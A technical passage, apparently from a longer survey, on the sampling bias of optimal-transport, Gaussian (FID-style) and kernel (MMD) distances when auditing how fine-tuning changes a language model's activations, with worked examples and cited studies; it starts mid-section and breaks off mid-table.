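The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting what each distribution costs against itself:

S(P, Q) = cost(P, Q) − ½ cost(P, P) − ½ cost(Q, Q)

Feydy and colleagues prove that, for distributions with bounded range, S is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal.

This correction removes the bias that blurring causes, but not the bias from sampling. In practice, an auditor computes cost(P, P) by comparing a sample with itself. With weak regularisation, every activation is matched to its own copy at distance zero, so the subtracted terms are close to zero while the cost between two independent samples stays large. Quemy avoided this problem by comparing two independent samples.

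### Regularisation against sample size

Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved the first general bound on the sampling error of the entropic cost. For distributions with bounded range and a smooth cost, the expected error is at most of order

e^(κ/ε) × (1 + ε^(−d/2)) / √n

where κ grows with the range of the activations and d/2 is rounded down. The exponent of n is −1/2 in every dimension, as for a sample average, but the factor in front grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. With d = 4096, halving a small ε multiplies ε^(−d/2) by 2^2048. Keeping the bound at the same level would then take at least 2^4096 times as much data, which is also the factor needed to halve the error of the unregularised distance when the distributions are nearly equal.

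An auditor who wants the actual transport cost needs a small ε. Genevay and colleagues show that the raw entropic cost exceeds the transport cost by at most about 2εd ln(1/ε) when ε is small, so ε has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d to keep the same accuracy.

In 2019, Gonzalo Mena and Jonathan Niles-Weed removed the exponential factor from the constant and extended the result to distributions with unbounded range but light tails. Del Barrio and colleagues give the remaining factor as ε^(−d/2) and review two further bounds that depend on intrinsic dimension. In the first, the factor is at most the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the simpler of the two distributions. If that distribution has intrinsic dimension 20, halving ε multiplies the factor by about a million. In the second, the error is at most of order n^(−1/k) for intrinsic dimension k > 2 and any ε, so regularisation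 never gives a much worse rate than the unregularised distance.

Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors showed in 2020 that, for smooth densities, the Sinkhorn divergence approximates the squared Wasserstein distance well at much larger values of ε than the raw cost does. Using a larger ε makes the computation faster, but the number of samples required stays about the same.

Genevay and colleagues drew two independent samples from the same uniform distribution on a cube, so the true Sinkhorn divergence was zero, and averaged their estimates over 300 repetitions. For ε of 1 or more, the estimates fell with sample size at similar rates in all dimensions tested. For smaller ε, they fell more slowly in higher dimensions. The estimates varied least when ε was small and the dimension high, which is also where their bias is largest.

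A calculation for the earlier Gaussian example (d = 4096, with 1,000 separate inputs per model) illustrates the trade-off at the width of a language model. It does not come from a published audit.

The population values have a formula. For Gaussian distributions the best plan is also Gaussian, so the only unknown is the correlation ρ between the old and new values of a coordinate. If their standard deviations are σ and τ and their averages are equal, the cost per coordinate is

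σ² + τ² − 2ρστ − (ε/2) ln(1 − ρ²)

and the value of ρ that minimises it is (√(ε² + 16σ²τ²) − ε) / (4στ).

A lower bound is enough for the sampling floor, the average Sinkhorn divergence when nothing has changed. The cost between the two samples is at least the cost of the exact matching, which averages at least 7,716. Each sample's cost against itself is at most ε ln n, the cost of leaving every point in place. The floor is therefore at least 7,716 − 6.9ε.

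| ε | Raw cost, no change, unlimited data | Sinkhorn divergence, activations shrink by 10%, unlimited data | Sinkhorn divergence, no change, 1,000 inputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,722 | 39 | at least 7,709 |
| 10 | 7,388 | 14 | at least 7,647 |
| 100 | 8,110 | 1.5 | at least 7,025 |
| 1,000 | 8,184 | 0.15 | at least 808 |
| unlimited | 8,192 | 0 | 8.2 |

The true squared Wasserstein distance for the shrinkage is 41. With ε = 1, the Sinkhorn divergence would be close to that if the auditor had unlimited data, but the floor for 1,000 inputs is almost 200 times as large. With ε = 100, the population value falls to 1.5, but the floor barely changes, and even a million inputs per model would leave it above 6,100. Regularisation strong enough to remove the floor also makes the divergence insensitive to the shrinkage. Activations with a lower effective dimension would probably give a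 less extreme result, but an auditor would have to check this on the model being audited.

The last row of the table is the squared distance between the two average activations. When ε is unlimited, every plan becomes the independent plan, and the Sinkhorn divergence becomes

average ‖x − y‖² − ½ average ‖x − x′‖² − ½ average ‖y − y′‖² = ‖average x − average y‖²

This is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a very simple kernel that detects only differences in averages. If the cost is plain distance instead of squared distance, the limit is half the energy distance, an MMD that can detect any difference between distributions. In both cases, the fast rate at strong regularisation is the rate of an MMD, and an auditor who reports such a value as a Wasserstein distance is mislabelling it.

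Shifts are an exception. Adding the same vector of length 10 to every new activation raises the Sinkhorn divergence by 100 on average at every ε, so strong regularisation removes the floor without reducing the signal. But an auditor who expects a shift can compare the average activations without running Sinkhorn's algorithm.

In a paired design, the divergence is exactly zero when nothing has changed. With small displacements and weak regularisation, it is close to the mean squared displacement, because the exact matching pairs each activation with its own counterpart. With strong regularisation, it is again the squared distance between the averages. ε therefore matters in both designs, and a published Sinkhorn divergence is hard to interpret without knowing its value.

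For a fixed ε, a statistical test is possible in principle. Del Barrio and colleagues report that when the two distributions are equal, the estimate eventually shrinks like 1/n, and n times the estimate converges to a known type of distribution. The exact shape of that limit depends on the unknown distribution of activations, so the auditor can't look up a threshold in a table, and del Barrio and colleagues describe estimating the shape consistently as an open problem.

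### One direction at a time

In one dimension, optimal transport is just sorting: the smallest old value goes to the smallest new value, the next to the next, and so on. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this in any number of dimensions. The auditor draws L random directions, each a vector u of length 1, and computes the inner product of u with every activation. For each direction, the auditor sorts the old and new values separately and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. The squared sliced distance is the average over all the directions:

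SW² = average over u of W₂²(u·x, u·y)

Sorting is so cheap that the method works for millions of activations.

Each comparison is one-dimensional, so the sampling error doesn't follow the slow n^(−1/d) rate. Kimia Nadjahi and co-authors proved in 2020 that the sliced distance's sampling error shrinks at the one-dimensional rate whatever the width. Del Barrio and colleagues review later results with weaker assumptions, including one showing that the error of SW² is of order n^(−1/2) when the distributions differ.

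In the Gaussian example, the projection onto any direction is a standard normal variable. For two sorted samples of 1,000 such values, the average squared difference between values of the same rank is about 0.006. This is the floor of SW² at any width d, including 4096.

However, the signal is also much smaller. When every activation moves by the same vector z, the projections onto u move by u·z. Since z has only a small component along most directions, the average of (u·z)² is ‖z‖²/d. For a shift of length 10 and d = 4096,

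SW² = 100/4096 = 0.024, so SW = 10/64 = 0.16

The sliced distance is 64 times smaller than the true distance. Even the largest shift along any of 1,000 random directions would typically be only about 0.5.

For a shift, multiplying SW² by d undoes this dilution and restores the true value of 100. Quemy used this rescaled quantity and showed that it never exceeds the squared Wasserstein distance, with equality for a shift or a uniform rescaling. For other changes it can be far too small. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles the standard deviation along one direction, from 1 to 2, and changes nothing else. The true squared distance is 1. A random direction u captures only about 1/d of that direction's variance, so the projected standard deviation changes by about 1.5/d. The square of this change, averaged over all directions and multiplied by d, is only 6.75/d, or 0.0016.

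The table gives the rescaled values for the Gaussian example. The last column assumes an independent design with 1,000 inputs per model and enough directions that the error from sampling them is negligible.

| What fine-tuning does | Squared W₂ | d × SW², unlimited data | d × SW², 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Shifts all activations by one vector of length 10 | 100 | 100 | 126 |
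| Shrinks all activations by 10% | 41 | 41 | 64 |
| Doubles the standard deviation along one direction | 1 | 0.0016 | 26 |

For changes that affect the whole cloud, this is much better than the unsliced estimate, which has a squared floor of at least 7,716 and falls when the activations shrink. But many changes that interest auditors are confined to a few directions. For instance, refusal training might split activations into two groups along a single direction without moving their average, and a random projection would mix that direction with thousands of others.

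Quemy's measurements show how much slicing can lose on real activations, even after a projection to 16 dimensions. Between layers 10 and 11 of Pythia-160m, the exact matching cost, with the floor subtracted, was 99 per cent of the tokens' movement apart from their common shift. The rescaled sliced cost, averaged over 2,000 directions, was 46 per cent. At the last layer of Pythia-410m, the figures were 99 and 49 per cent. Each direction has its own best pairing, and these pairings can differ, so the sliced cost can be well below the cost of any single pairing of whole activations.

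A few coordinates with very large variance can also hide a shift. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1000 and the others have 1, the average variance of a projection rises from 1 to about 245. The floor of SW² rises by the same factor, from 0.006 to about 1.5, while a shift of length 10 contributes only 0.024. The auditor would have to remove or rescale such coordinates first, and report doing so.

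The choice of directions adds a separate error, which more inputs can't reduce. For a shift in a wide model, (u·z)² has a standard deviation across directions of about √2 times its average. The relative error of SW² from using L directions is therefore about √(2/L), whatever the width. That is 20 per cent for 50 directions, 4.5 per cent for 1,000 and 1 per cent for 20,000. With 50 directions, two shifts of equal length, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless ones, would typically appear to differ by about a quarter. Adding projections takes little compute, so an auditor has little reason to accept this error.

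The max-sliced distance avoids dilution by searching for the single direction with the largest difference instead of averaging over directions. del Barrio and colleagues cite error bounds for it that don't depend on the dimension, but they do depend on the spread of the activations, which grows with the width in the Gaussian example. The search also fits noise. Even when nothing has changed, the direction that joins the two sample averages gives a squared distance of at least 8.2 on average, and the search may find a direction that gives a larger one.

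### Comparing distances within each model

Wasserstein, entropic and sliced distances all compare an old activation with a new one coordinate by coordinate. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance makes no such comparison. It first computes the distances between activations within each model, and then looks for a pairing that preserves those distances as well as possible. In its most studied form, the formula is

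GW² = least average of (‖x − x′‖² − ‖y − y′‖²)²

where the plan pairs x with y and x′ with y′, and the average runs over all such pairs of pairs. If two activations are close together in one model and their partners are far apart in the other, the pairing has a high cost.

The method therefore works for models with different widths or unrelated coordinates. *Quantitative Stability and Sample Complexity for Regularized Gromov–Wasserstein Distance* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives aligning languages and aligning different measurements on single cells as applications. But a shift, rotation or reflection leaves all distances between a model's activations unchanged, so GW is zero for each of them and can't detect the shift of length 10 at any sample size. Unlike centred kernel alignment (CKA), GW also ignores which input produced which activation.

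GW is also hard to compute exactly, because the cost of pairing x with y depends on how the plan pairs everything else. No efficient exact algorithm is known in general. In practice, solvers start from some plan, compute the cost of each pair given that plan, solve the resulting ordinary transport problem, often with Sinkhorn's algorithm, and repeat with the new plan. They can stop at a local minimum, so the result may be larger than the true minimum.

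By 2026, statisticians understood the sampling error of this form of GW fairly well. Li and Chen review results showing that, for distributions with bounded range, the error of the estimated GW² shrinks like n^(−2/d), where d is the smaller of the two dimensions and is above 4. No other method has a substantially lower worst-case error. Later work extended the result to unbounded distributions with enough finite moments, and to some other versions of the distance. The rate matches that of the Wasserstein distance between clearly different distributions, so the error falls just as slowly as the sample grows.

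Adding an entropic penalty restores the n^(−1/2) rate. Li and Chen prove the same rate for a wider family of penalties, some of which allow sharper pairings than the entropic one. As with ordinary transport, the result holds for the regularised quantity at a fixed ε, and the constant depends on ε.

For some changes, GW can be more useful than its worst-case rates suggest. In the Gaussian example, the squared distances between activations in one model are nearly all the same, 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181. Any pairing of two independent samples therefore preserves them fairly well, and even a random pairing gives an average GW of at most 256. If fine-tuning shrinks all activations by 10 per cent, GW is about 1,557. An auditor with 1,000 inputs per model could easily detect this, but comparing the total variance of the two samples would also detect it, with far less work. Doubling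 the standard deviation along one direction gives a population GW of at most about 10, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise if the GW between two samples from an unchanged model is close to 256.

An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its original has shared coordinates and paired inputs. Gromov-Wasserstein distance uses neither, so it makes most sense when the two models have different widths or were trained separately.

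### A pilot with 256 passages

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) summarised how similar a language model's layers are to one another in a single number based on CKA. Because CKA has blind spots, they also checked whether GW gave similar results for three models.

For each model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each of 256 text passages, which gave one point per passage in each layer. They computed the distances between these points within each layer, divided them by their average so that only relative spacing mattered, and estimated GW without regularisation for every pair of layers. They then correlated the GW estimates with the CKA scores for the same pairs. A negative correlation means agreement, since GW measures difference and CKA measures similarity.

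| Rank correlation between | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW and CKA | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| GW and number of layers apart | +0.45 | +0.54 | +0.44 |
| CKA and number of layers apart | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.82 |

The signs agree in all three models, which is reasonable evidence that CKA alone doesn't produce the broad pattern of similarity falling as layers get further apart. The agreement is strong for Pythia-410M and much weaker for OLMo-2-7B.

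These are rank correlations, so they depend only on the order of the layer pairs. An upward error that was the same for every pair would leave them unchanged, so the pilot can't establish how large any GW value should be. Gahtan and colleagues say that a depth measure based on GW would be uncalibrated, because nobody has derived a reference value for GW like the one for CKA. Dividing by the average distance also removes any overall growth or shrinkage of the activations, which was the one change that GW detected easily in the Gaussian example.

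The pilot compares layers within one model on the same passages and gives no confidence intervals or noise floor for GW. For an audit of fine-tuning, it shows that the computation is feasible with 256 inputs, but not that 256 inputs are enough to measure a change. The weak correlation for OLMo-2-7B could come from sampling noise, from a solver that stopped at a local minimum, or from a real difference between what GW and CKA measure. Repeating the pilot on a second set of 256 passages and running the solver from several starting plans would help distinguish these explanations.

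## Gaussian approximations and projection to fewer dimensions

An auditor can avoid the matching problem by summarising each cloud of activations with its average and its covariance, which records each coordinate's variance and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If both clouds are Gaussian, these summaries determine the Wasserstein distance exactly. The auditor can also measure the distance in a few chosen dimensions instead of all 4096. Both shortcuts can make the sampling error much smaller. However, a covariance estimated from few activations also has a large bias, and badly chosen dimensions can leave out the change.

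### The formula for two Gaussians

For Gaussian distributions with averages m₁ and m₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂,

W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures*, credit the proof to Knott and Smith and to Givens and Shortt. The distance goes by the names of Fréchet and Bures. Its first part, the mean term, measures how far the centre of the cloud moved. The rest, the covariance term, measures how much the cloud's size and shape changed. If both clouds have the same principal directions, the covariance term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those directions.

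The formula gives a lower bound on the true squared distance even when the activations aren't Gaussian, as real ones aren't. The average squared move under any transport plan depends only on the averages, the covariances and the correlations between old and new coordinates, and the formula uses the correlations that make it smallest, among those the covariances allow. The bound can be loose. Suppose a coordinate that followed a standard normal distribution now takes only the values 1 and −1, equally often. Its average and variance are unchanged, so the formula gives 0, while the true squared distance is 0.40.

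### A covariance from too few activations

An example with two coordinates and two inputs per model shows the bias. Assume that fine-tuning changed nothing and that both coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Two points always lie on a line, so all of each sample's variance is in one direction. The lines from two samples usually point in different directions, and this difference increases the covariance term as if the shape had changed. The term averages 2 over repeated samples, although its true value is 0 and the two clouds have a combined variance of only 4.

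The same thing happens at the width of a language model. A sample of n activations has variance in at most n − 1 directions. In the earlier Gaussian example, with d = 4096 and n = 1,000, the estimated variance is zero in 3,097 directions. Along the other 999 principal directions, it ranges from about 1 to 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

With more inputs than coordinates the covariance is no longer singular, but the bias remains. When both estimates are close to the true covariance, the covariance term is about a quarter of the sum of squared differences between their entries. There are d² entries, and the difference between two independent estimates of an entry has a variance of about 2/n. The floor of the covariance term is therefore about

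d²/(2n)

When n and d are both large, random-matrix theory gives the same value for every n down to d. The floor of the mean term is 2d/n, which is smaller by a factor of d/4, or about 1,000 at this width. Reducing the covariance floor to 1 would take 8.4 million inputs per model.

As with exact matching, a real change can lower the estimate. If fine-tuning shrinks all activations by 10 per cent, the true squared distance is 41, but the estimate from 1,000 inputs falls from about 4,850 to 4,410. In this example, the shrinkage raises the estimate only if an auditor uses more than 20,480 inputs per model, which is five times the width.

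A low effective dimension doesn't guarantee a low floor. In the earlier example with one enormous coordinate, the effective dimension is only 1.01, but the other 4,095 coordinates would still produce about the same covariance floor as before.

Running both models on the same inputs greatly reduces the bias, because the two samples then share most of their sampling error. For example, a uniform shrinkage of 10 per cent gives a covariance term of about 41 at any sample size. Some bias can remain, because a rotation that leaves the population covariance unchanged still rotates the sample covariance and produces a positive distance.

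### Keeping only the standard deviations

The diagonal version of the formula ignores how coordinates vary together. It compares the standard deviations σᵢ and τᵢ of each coordinate in the two models:

diagonal distance² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Σᵢ (σᵢ − τᵢ)²

This needs d standard deviations instead of about d²/2 covariances, and its second part has a floor of d/n. The table gives the floors for the Gaussian example with independent samples, based on the calculation above rather than a published audit.

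| Inputs per model | Mean term (both versions) | Full covariance term | Standard deviations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2 | about 4,840 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 839 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 84 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 inputs, the 10 per cent shrinkage is easy to detect because it raises the squared diagonal distance from about 12 to 52. But a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 would add about 3,000 to the floor, so very large coordinates need the same treatment as for the sliced distance.

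The diagonal version misses changes in correlation. Suppose two coordinates with variance 1 go from a correlation of 0.9 to one of −0.9, so that they tend to move in opposite directions instead of together. Neither standard deviation changes, so the diagonal distance is 0, while the full formula gives a squared distance of 2.3.

Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, used the diagonal distance while fine-tuning PaliGemma2-3B, a model that takes images and text, to control a robot. Singh wanted to preserve the model's ability to answer questions about images. Before training, Singh recorded the average and variance of every coordinate in 26 layers over 3,000 visual questions. The penalty during training was the squared distance between each batch's averages and variances and the recorded ones, divided by the width of 2,048 and summed over layers. The method removed the part of each training update that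 worked against reducing this penalty. Afterwards the model scored 60.2 per cent on a separate set of visual questions, the same as before training, compared with 57.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the distance is useful for steering training, but an auditor couldn't interpret the penalty's level as a measure of drift. The recorded statistics came from visual questions and the batches from robot data, so the penalty would be positive even for the untouched model. It stayed between 712 and 758 over 1,500 steps, which would fit a large constant gap between the two kinds of input. Singh also counts a batch of 8 inputs with 512 tokens each as 4,096 samples, but tokens from the same input resemble one another, so the batch statistics are noisier than they would be with 4,096 independent samples.

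### What image researchers learned from FID

The best-studied use of the full formula is in judging image generators. Martin Heusel and co-authors introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and applies the Gaussian formula to the 2,048 activations of one layer. A low FID is supposed to mean that the generated images resemble real ones.

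In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues measured the FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The true distance should be close to zero, but the estimate from 10,000 images was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. Estimates at any one sample size varied very little.

The bias also depends on the generator, so comparing generators at the same sample size doesn't solve the problem. Bińkowski and colleagues built an example with 2,048 coordinates and two artificial generators whose true FIDs were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and they ranked the first generator as better in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, they ranked the two correctly in all 100.

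They also proved that no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions. Suppose the samples come from a mixture of two distributions, with a share α from one and 1 − α from the other. The expected value of any estimator that uses n samples is then a polynomial in α of degree at most n. The true FID contains a standard deviation, which is the square root of an expression in α and isn't a polynomial in general.

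An auditor who compares each of two fine-tunes with the same original model faces the same risk. One fine-tune may have the larger estimated distance only because its estimate has the larger bias.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found the dependence in real generators. Two networks with identical architecture, trained separately, swapped places as the number of images changed. The paper also explains the form of the bias. FID is a smooth but curved function of sample averages. The errors in those averages cancel to first order, but their squares don't, and the average squared error shrinks like 1/n. The estimate is therefore about

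true value + K/n

where K depends on the generator.

The remedy follows from this formula. Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images and computed FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, each with at least 5,000 images. They then fitted a straight line to the results as a function of 1/n. The line's value at 1/n = 0 estimates the FID for unlimited data. As a check, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were very accurate.

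The correction also works on the example where the plain estimate gave the wrong order. Extrapolating from the two sample sizes that Bińkowski and colleagues reported gives 1,122.3 and 1,116.6, which are in the correct order and each within 2 of the true value.

Extrapolation fails when the smallest subset has fewer inputs than the activation has coordinates, because the bias is then no longer proportional to 1/n. In the Gaussian example with d = 4096, the covariance floor is about 5,790 at n = 500 and 4,840 at n = 1,000. A line through these points, plotted against 1/n, predicts about 3,890 for unlimited data, but the true value is zero. The smallest subset Chong and Forsyth used had 5,000 images, about 2.4 times Inception's width. The same ratio for a language model of width 4096 would be about 10,000 inputs. In an audit with independent samples, both models' samples have to shrink together,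 because otherwise the extrapolated value still includes the bias from the sample that stayed fixed.

### Why removing the bias was not enough

Extrapolation can't recover information that the averages and covariances don't contain. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation (2024)* gives the example of a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall average and covariance as a single Gaussian. Both the ordinary and the extrapolated FID between the two are zero.

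In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception activations had nearly the same average and covariance as those of a reference set of photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs that were not in the reference set. Both faults of FID probably contributed. The 58.6 is almost entirely sampling bias, and the noise images avoided much of that bias because Chen had fitted them to the average and covariance estimated from the reference set.

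More data removes the bias in FID, but FID still can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance. For real CIFAR-10 images against other real ones, Chen measured an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. A line in 1/n through these two values reaches about 0.05 for unlimited data, close to the expected value of 0. A two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 24.5 and 2.00, so its extrapolated FID would also be close to 0. Extrapolated FID could likewise miss a split in activations caused by refusal training.

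Most replacements for FID use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which has an unbiased estimator. Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same Inception activations as FID. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposed CMMD, which uses activations from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. *TRIG* (2026) points out that CMMD changes both the activations and the distance, so when it disagrees with FID, we can't tell which change is responsible.

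Later work supports the change for small samples but does not treat the question as settled. *M3-Score (2026)* describes KID as far more reliable than FID at the sample sizes usual in medical imaging. According to *CADMA (2026)*, FID is still the dominant benchmark, and neither FID nor CMMD separates poor image quality from a lack of variety. Chen adds that an unbiased estimate can still have little power. With 100 coordinates and 100 samples, KID detected shrinkages of 5 to 25 per cent less than a quarter of the time.

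### Measuring in a subspace

An auditor can instead project the activations onto k directions. Projection can only shorten the distances between activations, so the projected Wasserstein distance never exceeds the full one. If the auditor fixed the directions before looking at the test data, the sampling error depends on k rather than d. In 16 fixed dimensions of the Gaussian example, the full Gaussian formula has a floor below 0.2 with 1,000 inputs per model. Quemy's measurements showed that the floor for exact matching still shrinks slowly in 16 dimensions.

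The difficulty with projection is choosing directions that contain the change. If fine-tuning shifts all activations by the same vector of length 10, projecting onto a random 16-dimensional subspace reduces the squared length of that shift from 100 to 0.4 on average.

Many analysts project onto the principal components, the directions with the most variance. These describe the original activations well, but a change can lie in other directions. Suppose that 50 directions have a standard deviation of 30 and the other 4,046 have a standard deviation of 1. The first 50 principal components carry 92 per cent of the variance. If fine-tuning moves every activation by 3 along one of the other directions, the old and new activations barely overlap in that direction, but projecting onto the 50 components removes the change completely.

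An auditor with a specific hypothesis can do better by choosing a subspace using other data, for example the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original model, estimated on prompts that the audit doesn't reuse. The distance then measures change only in those directions, so it can be zero even if the rest of the activation has changed.

### Searching for the directions that changed

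Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, studied the case where the auditor knows that the change is confined to k directions but doesn't know which ones. In their setup, an old activation is X₁ + Z and a new one is X₂ + Z, where X₁ and X₂ lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. Z is perpendicular to that subspace, has the same distribution in the old and new models, and is independent of X₁ and X₂.

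Their estimator searches all k-dimensional subspaces for the one in which the two samples are farthest apart. For W₂ and k above 4, its error is at most of order

n^(−1/k) + √(d log n / n)

The first term has k where the general rate has d, which is much better if k is small. The second term is the error added by searching. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that no method can avoid an error of order √(d/n), even when only one direction changed. For d = 4096, √(d/n) is about 2 with 1,000 inputs and falls to 0.1 only at about 410,000 inputs.

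The search can also be computationally hard. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that, within a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages, any accurate method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. They conjecture that no efficient method can exploit the low-dimensional structure in general. Practical searches may therefore miss the best subspace.

Whether the low-dimensional model fits fine-tuning depends on how fine-tuning changes the activations. In the Gaussian example, a common shift fits the model with k = 1. A 10 per cent shrinkage of all 4096 coordinates doesn't fit, and projecting onto 16 directions would reduce its squared distance from 41 to 0.16. Niles-Weed and Rigollet allow for some change outside the subspace. If the parts inside and outside the subspace are independent, the projected distance falls short of the full distance by at most the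 Wasserstein distance between the outside parts. The auditor would need to know that this Wasserstein distance is small, but estimating it is about as hard as the original problem.

### Choosing on one half, measuring on the other

Choosing a projection direction and measuring the distance along it with the same activations adds bias because the choice partly fits noise, as it does for the max-sliced distance. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 separate inputs per model and no real change, if an auditor projects the activations onto the line through the two sample averages, the projected averages will be nearly three standard deviations apart.

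Principal components carry the same risk when the auditor computes them from one of the samples being compared. In this example, the old sample has a standard deviation of about 3.0 along its own first principal component. A new sample from the same distribution has a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, so the activations appear to have become much less spread out. Picking the layer with the largest distance is a similar mistake.

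Sample splitting removes this bias. The auditor chooses the directions on one half of the inputs and measures on the other half, keeping all tokens from one text in the same half. If there is no real change and each half has 500 inputs per model, the difference between the held-out averages along a chosen direction has mean zero and standard deviation 0.06.

The measurement now tends to be too low instead of too high, because the chosen direction is only approximately right. When the true shift has length 10, the held-out difference is about 9.3. When the true shift has length 1, the difference is about 0.24. That is nearly four standard deviations from zero, so the shift is easy to detect, but its size is poorly estimated. Bińkowski and colleagues describe the same effect in image generators that learn a comparison function on one part of the data and apply it to another. The estimate is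 unbiased for the learned function but biased for the best possible one.

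## Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the energy distance compare two sets of activations without matching them or estimating a covariance. They need only averages over pairs of activations, within each model and between the two models. MMD averages how similar the pairs are, and the energy distance averages how far apart they are. Both are limits of the Sinkhorn divergence, as described earlier. They take little computation, the bound on their sampling error doesn't depend on the width, and a simple correction removes their bias. At the width of a language model, however, they can respond almost entirely to changes in the activations' mean and overall spread.

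### Averages over pairs

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two activations are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²)

It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets the distance at which similarity fades. Every kernel corresponds to a map φ into a feature space, usually one with infinitely many dimensions, in which k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The MMD is the distance between the average of φ(x) over the old activations and the average of φ(y) over the new ones. Multiplying out its square removes φ from the formula:

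MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent old activations, and y and y′ are independent new ones. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues turned this quantity into a statistical test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). With a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is also zero for different distributions that share their averages and covariances.

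The energy distance uses plain distances instead of similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖

The energy distance is MMD² with −‖x − y‖ in place of the kernel. It has no bandwidth to choose, and it is also zero only when the two distributions are equal.

### The 2/n term

The plug-in estimate averages over all pairs in the sample, including each activation paired with itself:

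biased MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Each of the first two sums contains n terms of the form k(xᵢ, xᵢ), and a Gaussian kernel gives every one of them the value 1. They contribute n/n² = 1/n per sample, or 2/n in total. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by the number of remaining pairs:

unbiased MMD² = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ)] − (2/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

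When nothing has changed and the samples are independent, the average of the biased estimate is

(2/n) × (1 − average k(x, x′))

The floor is therefore close to 2/n when the bandwidth is so narrow that different activations have almost no similarity, and lower when the bandwidth is wide. In the earlier Gaussian example (d = 4096, variance 1, 1,000 separate inputs per model), squared distances between activations are close to 8,192. If γ² = 8,192, the average similarity is 1/e, or 0.37, and the floor is 0.0013 instead of 2/n = 0.002. The plug-in energy distance also has a floor, because it includes each activation's distance to itself, which is zero. This floor is twice the average distance between different activations, divided by n, which is 0.18 in this example.

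The unbiased estimate can be negative, and often is when nothing has changed. An auditor should report negative values as they are, because replacing them with zero would reintroduce an upward bias. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) gives formulas for computing an error bar on the estimate.

In a paired design, the word "unbiased" can mislead. The last sum then includes k(xᵢ, yᵢ), the similarity between the old and new activations for the same input, which is usually high. If nothing has changed, the biased estimate is exactly zero and the unbiased formula above averages −(2/n) × (1 − average k(x, x′)). Gretton and colleagues also give a version for equal sample sizes that drops these matched terms:

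(1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)]

This version of the estimator is stated for independent samples, but every term compares activations from two different inputs, so it stays unbiased when both models run on the same inputs. An auditor with paired activations should use it.

### Scores just above 20

*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of MMD values in which the 2/n term probably accounts for most of every number. The paper's benchmark tests how well fine-tuned models answer questions about images from unfamiliar datasets. Huang and colleagues mainly measured how unfamiliar each dataset is with the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an embedding (here, an activation averaged over tokens) lies from the training average, in units of the training data's spread. As a check, they also computed MMD for embeddings from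 PaliGemma-3B before and after fine-tuning on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. They used 1,000 examples per dataset and a Gaussian kernel with parameter 1, and multiplied the results by 10,000.

With n = 1,000, the self-similarity terms alone give 2/1,000, which becomes 20 after multiplication.

| Dataset | Range of reported scores | Range after subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 itself | 20.02–20.17 | 0.02–0.17 |
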